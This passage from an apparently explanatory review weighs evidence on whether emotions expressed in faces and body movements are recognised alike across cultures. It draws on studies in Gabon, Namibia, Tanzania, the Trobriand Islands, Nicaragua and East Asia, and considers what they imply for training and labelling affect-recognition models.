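Elfenbein and colleagues addressed the problem in Quebec and Gabon by showing judges both free poses and standardised photographs, for which researchers had told white and African people exactly which muscles to contract. The in-group advantage was about zero for the standardised photographs, which covered only six emotions, but about four points for free poses of the same six. This is good evidence against the idea that people make less effort with faces from another ethnic group, or rely on stereotypes about them, since either habit should have affected both sets.

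One weakness of the comparison, however, is that the judges recognised the standardised expressions about 61% of the time, compared with 39% for free poses of the same emotions. Matsumoto had suggested that an in-group advantage might appear only for moderately clear expressions, because everyone recognises the very clear ones and nobody recognises the very unclear ones. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the Gabonese judges still missed about half of the standardised expressions, which left plenty of room for them to do better with African faces. A stronger test would blur the standardised photographs until they were as hard to recognise as the free poses.

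Some cultural differences may remain even when people use the same facial muscles to express an emotion. In *Nonverbal “Accents”*, Marsh, Elfenbein and Ambady (2003) showed people standardised photographs of Japanese nationals and Japanese Americans. Viewers guessed the posers' nationality at above-chance rates, and were more accurate when the faces showed emotion than when the same people looked neutral. Such accents help viewers tell where someone is from but do not necessarily make the emotion harder to recognise.

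Familiarity conflicts with dialect theory less than motivation does, because observers can become familiar with local forms of expression only if such forms exist. Elfenbein and colleagues point to evidence that the in-group advantage is smaller among people who attend university abroad, and that it shrinks after observers receive feedback on their answers. Elfenbein and Ambady (2003), in *Cultural Similarity's Consequences*, also linked the size of the advantage to how much the two cultures differ. *Cultural in-group advantage* reports that African American, European American, African and European students in the United States sometimes showed an advantage by culture and less often by race. These findings suggest that people learn local forms. Motivation may still contribute, since in some experiments people judged expressions more accurately when they believed that the person expressing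 the emotion belonged to their own group.

The cause of the in-group advantage matters for affect models. If the advantage came only from observers making less effort to read other groups' expressions, a model trained on intended labels would not acquire it, although one trained on labels from careless outsiders could. If it comes from dialects, any model trained on one group's movements will be less suited to another's.

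### A shared model with local adjustments

Dialect theory suggests training one model on recordings from every culture, then adding a small adjustment for each. The shared part would learn the common forms, and the adjustment would change how the model interprets the few movements that differ. If body movements are as similar across cultures as the poses in Quebec and Gabon, this approach should need far fewer recordings from each culture than training a separate model for each would.

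A model could handle some dialect differences without knowing where a person is from. Many Gabonese students used a tilt to the right for sadness, while the Quebec students made it only twice, both times for serenity. A model could learn the tilt as an extra sign of sadness from the Gabonese recordings, with little risk of misreading people in Quebec. This is a covariate shift, and more varied data would largely fix it.

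Other differences do require information about culture. A model might have to choose between shame and contempt from a lowered head alone. In Quebec, ten students lowered their heads for shame and none for contempt, so shame would be the obvious answer. In Gabon, the counts were 19 and 6, so the odds of shame would be only about three to one. A lowered head is therefore stronger evidence of shame in Quebec than in Gabon, which is a mild concept shift. More pooled data would not give the right odds for both groups unless the model could also tell them apart.

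The adjustment should change these odds without assuming that everyone in a country uses the local form. A Gabonese student living in Montreal, for example, might use either form or both. Even in the original sample, the statistical model assigned about a quarter of the happy poses to the wrong group, and Elfenbein and colleagues expected it to do worse with new people.

To find out whether a model has a dialect problem, engineers also need a balanced design, with one model trained on each culture and both models tested on both cultures. Judges from Quebec recognised anger in 47% of the Quebec photographs and 26% of the Gabonese ones. But the Gabonese judges also found Gabonese anger harder to recognise, at 33% compared with 39% for the Quebec photographs, and the in-group advantage was only about eight points. If developers tested only a Quebec-trained model and it had the same scores as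 the Quebec judges, they might wrongly attribute the whole 21-point drop to culture. If the dialect view is right, each model will do relatively better on the culture it was trained on, and a shared model with local adjustments should recover most of the accuracy that each model loses on the other culture.

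## The view that observers learn what movements mean

Constructionists, including the American psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Maria Gendron, argue that no movement has a fixed emotional meaning, whereas according to basic emotion theory and dialect theory, an angry movement looks angry, at least to people from the same culture. In the constructionists' view, observers infer an emotion from the movement, the situation, their own experience and the emotion concepts they have learned, which differ between languages and cultures. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open, in which her face does not look triumphant until viewers see the full photograph.

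Constructionists expect observers from different cultures to interpret some expressions in similar ways, because similar situations occur in many cultures. They also accept that people everywhere can probably tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones. But they deny that observers can know from an expression alone which specific emotion somebody feels.

The psychologists Carlos Crivelli and Alan Fridlund hold a related view, called behavioural ecology, in which displays serve to influence other people. *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a pout, which tends to attract help and protection. A person may pout because they are hurt, flirting or running a con, so on this view a pout is better evidence of what they want than of what they feel.

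Almost all the evidence for these two views concerns the face rather than the body, although one experiment used Iranian dance. Context could matter even more for the body, because people also use their arms and legs for practical tasks. But observers might agree more about what a body is doing, since anyone can recognize a punch. The point-light test by Cheng and colleagues fits the constructionist view fairly well, because recognition of anger varied greatly between scenarios.

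### How a test can raise agreement

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions. They concluded that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on more often than chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to identify an emotion from a face. They cite a study of millions of online images that found 17 distinct facial expressions associated with happiness and five with anger.

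They also argue that researchers have overestimated how much observers agree, because most experiments use forced choice. By their count, 95% of the studies in Elfenbein and Ambady's meta-analysis used this format, which can raise agreement in several ways.

Asking participants to choose from a short list of emotion words excludes other interpretations. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks determined may have to choose between anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Anger is the closest, so they choose it, and the researcher records that they recognised anger. When experimenters told stories about determined or puzzled people, participants readily matched those words to scowls.

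A list also helps people who notice only whether an expression is pleasant and how agitated it is. As Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues explain in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, a person choosing from the same six words who sees that a face is unpleasant and agitated can rule out all but anger, disgust and fear. Guessing among those three gives the right answer a third of the time, twice the one in six expected by chance. A group could therefore score well above chance even if nobody in it recognised a specific emotion.

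Stories can also help participants choose the expected face. In Ekman and Friesen's New Guinea research, the story for disgust was "He is looking at something which smells bad". A participant could choose the face with the wrinkled nose because people wrinkle their noses at bad smells, without thinking about disgust.

Finally, participants can choose answers by elimination across trials. A participant who has already matched "happy", "sad" and "angry" to three faces may choose "afraid" for an unfamiliar expression because she hasn't used that word yet. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, note that tests with a fixed set of answers have even made invented emotions appear universal.

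Free labelling, in which observers use their own words, removes most of this help, and agreement usually falls. But experimenters can still steer the answers. Barrett and colleagues cite an account by Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman in New Guinea. When participants there gave answers such as "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead.

### Sorting photographs in Namibia

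If lists of words create much of the agreement, people should agree less when nobody supplies the words. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues tested this in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, published in 2014. They compared 54 Himba, herders from remote villages in northwestern Namibia, with almost 70 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African Americans posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression. Half the participants in each country repeatedly heard words for the six categories in their own language, and the other half heard none.

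Without the words, the Americans sorted happy, angry, fearful and neutral faces into separate groups, but mixed sadness with disgust. The Himba grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed fearful faces together, and had a mostly neutral group, but they mixed anger, sadness and disgust. When describing their piles, Himba participants used an average of 0.8 emotion words and 2.4 descriptions of actions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something". The Americans averaged 4.5 emotion words and 0.8 descriptions of actions.

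When they heard the emotion words, the Americans separated all six categories, while the Himba still had clear groups only for the smiling and the fearful faces. This is good evidence that the two populations sorted the faces differently, but weaker evidence that emotion words were responsible. On a measure of how consistently people put matching expressions together, Americans scored 67% and Himba 50%. The average across both populations was 54% without the words and 59% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

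The Himba sorted fearful faces into a group, which is also awkward for constructionists. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the Himba may have noticed only how agitated these faces were. The set had no surprised faces, so nobody had to tell fear from another wide-eyed expression.

### Free answers from the Hadza

The 2020 experiments by Gendron and colleagues used both free labelling and forced choice. The participants were Hadza, a people in northern Tanzania who still got most of their food by hunting and gathering, and a comparison group of Americans.

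In the first experiment, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans looked at six posed faces and said what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%. About half of the Hadza's answers described an action, compared with 6% of the Americans'. For the pouting face, 18 Hadza said something like "crying", while only five used a word for sadness. Most Hadza called the scowling face angry, but 11 also called the pouting face angry, and nine said the same of the gasping face that is supposed to show fear.

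In the second experiment, participants heard a short story that named an emotion, then chose between photographs of two expressions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the expressions differed in both pleasantness and agitation, the Hadza chose the expected one 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the Americans. When the expressions were alike in both respects, the Hadza's score fell to 64%, while the Americans still scored 87%.

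A standard correction for guessing subtracts the chance score and divides by the difference between a perfect score and chance. It lowers the Hadza's score from 80% to 61% on the easier trials and from 64% to 28% on the harder ones. More than half of their apparent success on the easier trials therefore seems to have come from distinguishing broad kinds of feeling. Differences in pleasantness probably helped most, since the Hadza scored only 62% when the faces differed in agitation alone.

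### A "fear" face that looks threatening

The Hadza often failed to see the expected emotion, but people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea consistently saw a different one. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues showed six faces to adolescents there. They asked 36 to find the person who felt each emotion, and another 36 to find the person with each social motive, such as threatening someone. The gasping face, which has wide eyes and an open mouth, was the most popular choice for fear, at 39%. But 56% chose the same face for anger, and only 6% chose the scowl. In the group asked about motives, 69% chose the gasping face for threat.

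The researchers had not expected this, so they ran a second study with new photographs and new participants. They asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% chose the scowl. The Spaniards chose the scowl most often, at 47%. The question was about what the person would do, so an inexact translation of "anger" or "fear" can't easily explain the result.

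The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that this use of the gasping face as a threat would count as an unusual local influence under basic emotion theory. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that people in several other small societies in Africa, the Amazon and the Pacific also use the face this way. Māori dancers, for example, make a similar face with the tongue out.

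Crivelli's results may also not be very consistent, a concern that Suttie (2017) attributes to the psychologist Disa Sauter. The results for smiling do vary a lot. All 36 Trobrianders in the 2016 threat study matched the smile to happiness, but only 58% did so in the other study by Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues. Each child in that study was asked about only one emotion, to prevent answering by elimination, which left only about 14 children per emotion. The findings for the gasping face are better supported, because they were similar across two samples and two kinds of question.

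### Mental images of facial expressions

All these experiments used expressions that Western researchers had chosen. Rachael Jack and colleagues at the University of Glasgow instead used random ones. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes the method. A computer animates a face moving a few randomly chosen muscles for about a second, and the observer says which emotion, if any, the face shows. After thousands of animations, the researchers can calculate which movements lead that observer to answer, for example, "anger", and use them to estimate the observer's mental image of an angry face.

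In 2012, Jack and colleagues compared 15 European and 15 Chinese observers. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, the Europeans associated each of six emotions with its own set of muscle movements, while the Chinese observers' images of different emotions overlapped. The Europeans relied more on the mouth, and the Chinese observers more on the eyes. The University of Glasgow announced the result under the headline *Darwin was wrong*.

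Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the headline claim was too strong. Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, showed 2,400 random animations to each of 60 East Asian and 60 Western European observers. They trained a statistical classifier on the mental images from one culture and tested it on those from the other. It still identified happiness, surprise and sadness accurately, but was less accurate for anger, disgust and fear. Barrett and colleagues also describe a 2016 study in which Jack's team reduced 62 expressions from British and Chinese observers to four patterns common to both cultures.

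The two sides disagree partly about emphasis. Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2013) answered universalists' objections to the 2012 study in *Reply to Sauter and Eisner*, arguing that "differences outweigh commonalities". In any case, these experiments measure only what observers expect a face to look like.

### The universalists' reply

Universalists point out that agreement above chance needs an explanation, even if it falls well short of 100%. Discover's *Emotions are Still Universal* makes this argument about an earlier experiment by Jack and colleagues, in which East Asians chose from seven possible answers and scored 58%, compared with the 14% expected from random guessing. Someone who could judge only pleasantness and agitation would get about a third of the unpleasant, agitated faces right, so that ability alone probably can't explain the 58%.

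East Asian observers could have learned Western expressions from films, but this is less likely for the most isolated Hadza, who had no schooling and spoke little Swahili. They still chose the expected face about 60% of the time when both faces showed equally unpleasant and agitated emotions. That is only modestly above chance, and the stories may have helped, but it suggests they recognised something more specific than a bad feeling.

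Free labelling has its own bias, because it tests vocabulary as well as perception. A person may recognise fear but have no common word for it, or may find it more natural to describe what someone is doing. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, while English has hundreds for emotions alone. Crivelli and colleagues found no exact word for surprise in the Trobrianders' language.

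Judging by the Hadza results, free labelling may underestimate recognition of some emotions and overestimate it for others. Only 7% of the Hadza volunteered a word for fear when they saw the gasping face. But when they heard a story about fear and had to choose between two unpleasant, agitated faces, they picked the gasping one 72% of the time, or 44% after the correction for guessing. For anger, 67% called the scowl angry in free labelling, but the corrected score for choosing it was only 22%. They probably looked better at recognising anger than they were because they used the word for it often.

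The argument about labels also does little to rebut the evidence from athletes. Jessica Tracy, who ran the research on pride, told Suttie that displays by people blind from birth are "pretty compelling evidence" of universality. Constructionists can answer that people everywhere may tend to make some of the same movements but learn much of what those movements mean.

### Labels as judgments

If constructionists are right, a training label records what one group of people thought in one context. A model could learn from the Spanish adolescents' answers that Spaniards often expect a scowling man to attack, but not whether he will attack or whether he is angry.

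Pooling labels from different groups would make this model worse. Among Spaniards, 47% chose the scowl, compared with 16% of Trobrianders, so a model trained on equal numbers of both would predict about 32%, which is wrong for each group. Because this is a concept shift, the model needs an input that specifies whose judgment to predict. Engineers could also model individual observers, since people within a culture disagree.

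The labels also depend on what the labellers saw and which answers they could give. People who watch a whole scene may label a movement differently from people who see only a skeleton. A model with twelve possible outputs is limited to a fixed list of answers, as a person is in a forced-choice test. Developers should record the context and the list of answers with each label, and let labellers say "none of these" or use their own words.

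Labels based on the emotion a performer intended to express record what the performer thinks that emotion should look like, so they don't solve the problem. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett argues that brief prompts, such as asking people to imagine that a cousin has died, encourage stereotyped expressions. Detailed scenarios may produce more varied movement.

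If every labeller thinks that a woman with a lowered head is ashamed, a model that answers "shame" will get a perfect score, even if she is only tired. This mismatch between labels and feelings is one reason for legal scepticism about emotion recognition.

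## Do people from different cultures read the same movement alike?

Most of the experiments behind the three views used faces. Fewer researchers have shown the same bodies to people from different cultures, and their findings are easy to overstate. When two groups both recognise an expression more often than chance, it means something similar to many people in each group, but one group may still recognise it better than the other. An engineer who wants to hire labellers in one country and use their labels in another needs the two groups to recognise expressions about equally well and make similar mistakes.

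### Still postures in Nicaragua

The best evidence of above-chance recognition comes from Witkower and colleagues' study of 113 Mayangna adults in a forest reserve in Nicaragua. Of these adults, 73% had never seen an American film and 79% had never used the internet. They were shown pictures of 13 famous people, including Michael Jordan and Donald Trump, and on average identified fewer than one.

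In each trial, participants saw four photographs of the same person with the face blurred. The person raised their fists in the angry posture, leaned back with hands held out for protection in the fearful one, and slumped their shoulders and hung their head in the sad one. The fourth posture was neutral. The researchers asked participants to pick the photograph in which the person was angry, afraid, sad or "neither happy nor sad", a phrase they used because the local language has no clear word for neutral. Two people had posed for the photographs, so each participant made eight choices. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

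| Participants looked for | Chose sad posture | Chose angry posture | Chose fearful posture | Chose neutral posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | **86%** | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Angry | 4% | **73%** | 17% | 7% |
| Afraid | 40% | 4% | **47%** | 9% |
| Neither happy nor sad | 17% | 16% | 14% | **54%** |

All four scores were reliably above chance, but with about 226 answers to each question, any score over roughly 31% would have been. The scores for sadness and anger were so far above that threshold that the Mayangna must have understood something about those postures.

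The score for fear is much less convincing. Someone who could rule out the angry and neutral postures, then guessed between the other two, would be right half the time. The Mayangna did no better than that, and the gap between 47% and 40% is small enough to be chance. Yet when they looked for a sad person, they hardly ever picked the fearful posture. Witkower and colleagues don't have an explanation for this asymmetry. One possible reason is that the questions were translated from English into Spanish and then into Mayangna and Miskito, and the final word for "afraid" may also describe somebody who looks dejected.

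The results were similar, though a little lower, among the 30 most isolated participants. They had never left Nicaragua, used the internet or seen an American film or television show, and they recognised neither the celebrities nor their own president. They scored 77% for sadness and 65% for anger. When they looked for fear, they chose the fearful posture 43% of the time and the sad posture just as often.

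Recognition differed across cultures. When 150 Americans took nearly the same test online, they scored over 90% on all four postures. The Mayangna scored at least 4 points lower for sadness, 17 for anger and 43 for fear. Unfamiliarity with tests and photographs could explain some of this, but it should have lowered all the scores, and the score for sadness was barely affected. Most of the gap for fear therefore probably comes from the fear posture or the word for fear. The people in the photographs were of Western European descent, so the study doesn't show whether the Mayangna would have recognised fear more easily in one another.

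Some of the usual objections to forced choice are weaker here. All three emotions are unpleasant, so participants could not succeed by telling good feelings from bad. Fear and anger are both agitated states, yet people looking for fear chose the angry posture only 4% of the time. Participants also don't seem to have relied much on elimination, since 82% of them chose the same photograph for more than one question at least once.

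A harder problem is that participants may infer the emotion from the action. A man with raised fists looks as if he is about to hit someone, so a participant could work out that he must be angry. Basic emotion theorists can reply that attacking is part of anger, but the test still doesn't show whether participants saw anger or only expected a fight.

### Moving dots in a Cambodian village

Photographs leave out speed and rhythm, which emotion models use heavily. Parkinson and colleagues studied movement in a 2017 experiment in L'ak, the Kreung village where Sievers and colleagues had tested their bouncing ball. Open Development Mekong's *R’kiri tribe gets emotional* describes how the researchers attached markers to the limbs of a villager known for his music and dancing, and asked him to act out anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Americans then guessed which emotion he was expressing.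 According to the article, the Americans saw only moving dots, but Witkower and colleagues write that his body was fully visible. They add that the Americans reliably recognised several of his displays.

The villagers also judged point-light displays made in the West. According to Witkower and colleagues, 16 of them reliably identified anger but did not recognize fear or sadness at rates significantly above chance.

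Open Development Mekong presents this study as showing that bodily expression is universal, while Cheng, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward an Asian-based bodily movement database for emotional communication*, cite it for the importance of culturally specific cues. Witkower and colleagues' results support neither summary very well. They are good evidence that people can recognise anger across a large cultural distance, but they provide little evidence about fear and sadness, because a sample of 16 people is too small. If 16 people each gave one answer from a list of five, for example, at least seven (44%) would have to be right for the result to be reliably better than guessing. A group that could really recognise fear 35% of the time would usually fall short of that threshold.

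The dots may also have made fear harder to see. Witkower and colleagues point out that a person holding their fists in front of them and a person holding up their palms for protection can look identical as points of light. *Developmental Changes in Emotion Recognition from Full-Light and Point-Light Displays* notes that adults generally recognise emotions better when they can see the whole body. When Cheng and colleagues used 57 points instead of 18 for their Taiwanese performers, recognition of fear rose from 47.7% to 56.7%, and recognition of disgust from 19.4% to 29.3%. Those gains are about as large as the 9.3-point in-group advantage that Elfenbein and Ambady estimated across all their studies. A difference between the Mayangna and the Kreung could therefore come from the displays rather than the people.

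### Japanese performers and foreign observers

Other researchers directly compared observers from two or more cultures. Sogon and Masutani (1989) filmed four Japanese actors from behind, which hid their faces. The actors expressed seven emotions, along with affection, anticipation and acceptance, and Japanese and American observers judged the expressions.

Japanese and American observers agreed closely on sadness, fear and anger. They agreed less on joy and surprise, and they interpreted affection, anticipation and acceptance differently. The agreement on sadness and anger fits the Mayangna results, and the differences suggest that people from different cultures may be less likely to read warmer or subtler states alike. But the Japanese and American observers had far more contact with each other's cultures than the Mayangna had with either, so their agreement on fear could be partly learned.

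Americans identified disgust in the Japanese actors but Japanese observers did not, which is the opposite of an in-group advantage. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people in Asian cultures sometimes conceal disgust and contempt, which may be less welcome where social harmony is highly valued. If so, Japanese observers may have had less practice at recognising these emotions, though that wouldn't explain why Americans could recognise disgust in the Japanese actors. Americans may have answered "disgust" more often when unsure, which would have given them more correct answers even if they understood the actors no better.

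The contempt results are also confusing. Sogon and Masutani report that Japanese observers did not identify contempt, but Cheng and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, say the Japanese observers detected it better than Americans did. Both could be true if they did badly and the Americans did even worse.

*Cross-cultural differences in recognizing affect from body posture* (Kleinsmith, De Silva and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2006) compared observers from Japan, Sri Lanka and the United States. The researchers used motion capture to record 13 people expressing emotions through posture, then showed the observers still images of avatars in those postures. According to Cheng and colleagues, Japanese observers were slightly better than the others at recognising fear and anger. This could be an in-group advantage, since most of the people recorded were Japanese, or the Japanese observers could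 have been better at judging fear and anger in anyone. Matsumoto complained of the same ambiguity in studies of faces that showed every group a single set of expressions.

Kleinsmith and colleagues linked the differences between observers to measurable features of the postures, then trained a separate recognition model for each culture. One of their methods, mixture discriminant analysis, represents each emotion as several clusters of similar postures and assigns a new posture to the emotion whose clusters fit it best. Using several clusters helps because people can look sad in more than one way. With separate models, the same posture can be classified as fear for Japanese observers and as another emotion for Sri Lankan observers.

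Separate models don't prove that cultures differ, however. Models trained on two groups of Japanese observers would also differ slightly, because individuals disagree. It would be more convincing if the Japanese and Sri Lankan models each predicted the answers of new observers from their own country better than the other model did.

Culture may also affect how people interpret bodies more than how they interpret faces. Cheng and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Hall, Chia and Wang in which American and Chinese schoolchildren differed significantly in how they interpreted posture and gesture, but not facial expressions. If that result generalizes, evidence from faces could make bodily expressions look more universal than they are.

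### Iranian dance and the tendency to see joy

Two groups can also recognise emotions equally often but interpret movements differently. Dance experiments are useful for studying this because people learn to expect particular emotions from particular dances.

*An enculturation-induced joy bias for emotion recognition in full-body-movement* (Christensen, Frieler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2000 study by Hejmadi, Davidson and Rozin in which Indian and American participants watched videos of classical Indian dance. The two groups did not differ in how well they recognised the emotions. However, as with the portrayal of wonder from the *Natyasastra*, performances by trained dancers are weak evidence about everyday movement.

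Christensen and colleagues studied Iranian classical dance, which people perform mostly at weddings, birthdays and other private gatherings. It normally expresses joy, and dancers rarely use it for anger, fear or sadness. The researchers predicted that people who had grown up with Iranian culture would tend to see joy in the dance even when the dancer intended another emotion.

A professional dancer performed 20 short sequences five times each, to express anger, fear, joy, sadness and no emotion. The steps stayed the same, so observers had to judge the emotion from how she performed them. The researchers turned each six-second clip into a white silhouette on a black background, without a face, costume or music. In the first experiment, 40 Iranian and 40 English participants judged the 100 clips, choosing from five answers.

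Iranian and English participants identified the emotion correctly 41.6% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Sadness was easiest to recognise, at 56.1%, and fear was hardest, at 31.8%. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between the two groups, either overall or for particular emotions.

That finding is weaker evidence of equal recognition than it seems, because the statistical analysis adjusted for each person's experience of Iranian and English traditions and arts. Every English participant scored zero on the questionnaire about Iranian traditions. So the analysis in effect compared Iranian and English people as if they had the same cultural experience, which removes much of the difference the experiment was meant to study. In a second experiment, a similar adjustment gave an estimate that Iranians recognised 87% of neutral clips, with a confidence interval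 that reached an impossible 122%.

The groups did differ in how often they answered "joy", which was the intended emotion in 20% of the clips. Iranians chose it 27.6% of the time and English participants 21.3%. The second experiment added 40 people of "Southeast Asian" background who had grown up in England, although several had South Asian mother tongues, such as Gujarati and Punjabi. In that experiment, Iranians chose joy 37% of the time, the English group 28% and the third group about 30%.

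A tendency like this can make people look better at recognising joy than they are. Suppose two observers each judge 20 joyful clips and 80 others. The first answers "joy" 21 times, 9 of them correctly, and the second answers "joy" 28 times, 11 of them correctly. The second observer recognised more of the joyful clips, but also called 17 others joyful, compared with 12 for the first. The extra hits and mistakes can cancel out, leaving both with the same overall accuracy.

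Participants with more experience of Iranian traditions saw joy more often. The correlation was 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, which means this experience accounted for about 15% and 8% of the variation between people. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the degree of enculturation matters, not group membership. But they calculated these correlations across all participants, so the results may partly reflect the difference between Iranians and everyone else. A better test would compare Iranians with each other, to see whether those with the most exposure to the traditions see joy most often. Dancing may also have contributed, since more than half of the Iranians in the first experiment danced as a hobby, compared with a tenth of the English participants.

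The second experiment also raises doubts about how clearly the dancer conveyed the emotions. It used only the 25 clips that people had recognised best in the first experiment, yet accuracy fell to 38.3%, below the earlier average for all 100 clips. Some decline is normal, because clips that do well partly by luck tend to do worse next time, but luck can't easily explain a fall below that average. Participants called half of the angry clips joyful and recognised anger only 22.8% of the time, not reliably better than guessing.

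The study used only one dancer, and all the Iranian participants lived outside Iran, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The direction of the effect makes sense, because someone who has seen this dance mainly at weddings has good reason to guess joy, and that guess may be closer to what the dance usually expresses than the intended label is. Christensen and colleagues think that bodily expression is universal and that people learn to sort it into emotion words. Their results support only the second claim, since all the participants had to pick a label.

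### Taiwanese and Japanese performers judged by East Asian students

Emotions can be hard to recognise even when performers and observers come from similar cultures. Cheng and colleagues ran almost the same experiment twice, showing students movements as moving dots and asking them to choose from eight answers. In the first experiment, reported in 2024, 22 university students from Hong Kong, Japan and Taiwan judged six Japanese performers. In the second, the DIEM-A test, 39 students judged six Taiwanese performers. The table shows how often the students chose the intended emotion. Random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

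| Intended emotion | Japanese performers | Taiwanese performers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Fear | 55.8% | 52.2% |
| Anger | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| Sadness | 39.5% | 45.9% |
| Joy | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| Surprise | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Disgust | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| Contempt | 21.2% | 32.3% |
| **Average** | **41.6%** | **43.3%** |

The individual performances varied too much to show that Taiwanese performers express joy more clearly, or that Japanese performers are better at expressing anger and surprise. Recognition of the 18 Taiwanese anger scenarios ranged from 1.3% to 97.4%, which gives the average for anger a standard error of about seven points. A different choice of performers and scenarios could easily remove the nine-point difference between the two databases. The observers were also different, which makes it even harder to attribute the gaps to the performers' cultures.

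Some of the failures probably have more to do with the labels than with the students. One performer imagined losing a loved one to murder, and only 1.3% of answers were "anger". The performance may well have looked like grief, which would be equally natural. The paper's text also gives 1.3% for a romantic betrayal, but its detailed results give 3.8%.

Performances based on the same imagined scenario can differ greatly in how clearly they convey an emotion. Three Taiwanese performers expressed joy by imagining eating delicious food. Students recognised joy in two of the performances more than 70% of the time, but in the third only 1.3% of the time. For Japanese performers who imagined a meal, recognition ranged from 4.5% to 95.5%.

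Culture can affect which emotion a performer thinks a situation calls for. For a neutral scenario, one Japanese performer imagined being told off by the boss, explaining in an interview that this is so common in hierarchical Japanese workplaces that people learn to be indifferent to it. Someone from elsewhere might expect fear or anger, and a model trained on the scenario's text as well as the movement could make the same mistake.

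All the observers were East Asian, so neither experiment shows whether outsiders would do worse, but both provide a baseline for comparison. If Brazilians scored 40% on the Taiwanese clips, for example, they would be only about three points below the students in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so their score would be little evidence of poor recognition across cultures.

### Scores from different tests

Observers averaged 41.6% both for the Japanese performers and for the Iranian dancer in Christensen and colleagues' first experiment. The people who watched the Iranian dancer had only five options, so they could get more right by guessing. After the standard correction for guessing, they scored 27%, and the students who watched the Japanese performers scored 33%. On the same corrected scale, the Mayangna scored 81% for sadness, 64% for anger and 29% for fear.

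Those figures don't show that the Mayangna understood anger better than the East Asian students. The Mayangna compared four photographs side by side, and European observers had already recognised the chosen postures more than 95% of the time. The students saw one clip at a time, without knowing whether its performer had made the emotion clear. Their answer options also included contempt and disgust, which are easy to confuse with anger.

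Differences in which emotions are easiest to recognise can also be misleading. Cheng and colleagues found that anger and fear were among the best recognised emotions in their Japanese performers. They compare this with several Western studies of moving dots or stick figures, but those studies disagreed with one another. Joy and grief were recognised best in a study of dancers, and anger and sadness in a study of people telling fairy tales while seated. Because Western rankings vary this much, a different ranking in Japan is not good evidence of a cultural difference.

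### How well each view fits the evidence from bodies

The evidence for basic emotion theory is strongest for anger and sadness. The Mayangna recognised both far more often than chance, the Kreung recognised anger from moving dots, and Japanese and American observers largely agreed about both. People in all these places probably did not learn entirely separate meanings for a slumped body or a raised fist. The evidence for fear is weaker, since the Mayangna often chose the sad posture instead and the result from the Kreung is unclear. The evidence from bodies alone is weaker still for joy and surprise, and it includes some disagreement between cultures.

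Universalists can't infer equal recognition from these findings. A posture that 90% of Americans and 47% of Mayangna call fearful is recognized above chance in both groups, but a model trained on the American labels would often disagree with the Mayangna. The dance studies that found no difference between groups don't show equal recognition either. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap they could ignore, and test enough people to rule out a larger one.

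Dialect theory predicts roughly this combination of shared recognition and local differences. It also predicts that people will do relatively better with performers from their own culture, but experiments on body movement have hardly tested this. In most of them, every group saw the same performers, who were European, Japanese or Iranian. The Japanese observers' slight lead in Kleinsmith and colleagues' study fits the theory, but the Americans' success at recognizing disgust in Japanese performers goes against it. Only a balanced design could separate the effect of dialects from general skill at recognizing emotion.

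Constructionists can point to the Iranian dance experiments, in which people with different experience tended to label identical movements differently. The Mayangna results are harder for them to explain. They count against the idea that people from distant cultures share only a sense of how good or how agitated somebody feels, because neither would have been enough to choose the right posture so often. Constructionists could still argue that participants recognised actions such as fighting and used the emotion words in the questions to match those actions to emotions. Asking the Mayangna to describe the postures in their own words, as Gendron and colleagues did with the Hadza and faces, would be a good way to test this.

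The kind of disagreement matters to engineers as much as its size. If Iranians and English people rank dance clips similarly from least to most joyful, but Iranians say "joy" more readily, a model can predict both groups' labels by using a lower threshold for Iranians. If the groups disagree about which clips are more joyful, changing the threshold won't help, and the model has to learn that some movements mean different things to each group. Engineers can't tell these cases apart from average accuracy alone, so researchers would need to publish each group's answers clip by clip.

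## Do people in different cultures move differently when they express the same emotion?

Experiments on observers can't show whether people in different cultures express an emotion with different movements, so researchers have filmed spontaneous behaviour, filmed people posing emotions on request, and asked people how they or others behave. Most affect models are meant for spontaneous behaviour, but researchers seldom know what the people filmed were feeling. In posed films the intended emotion is known, but the movements may be stereotypes. Reports are the easiest evidence to collect across many countries, but they depend on memory and stereotypes.

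### Spontaneous gestures in New York

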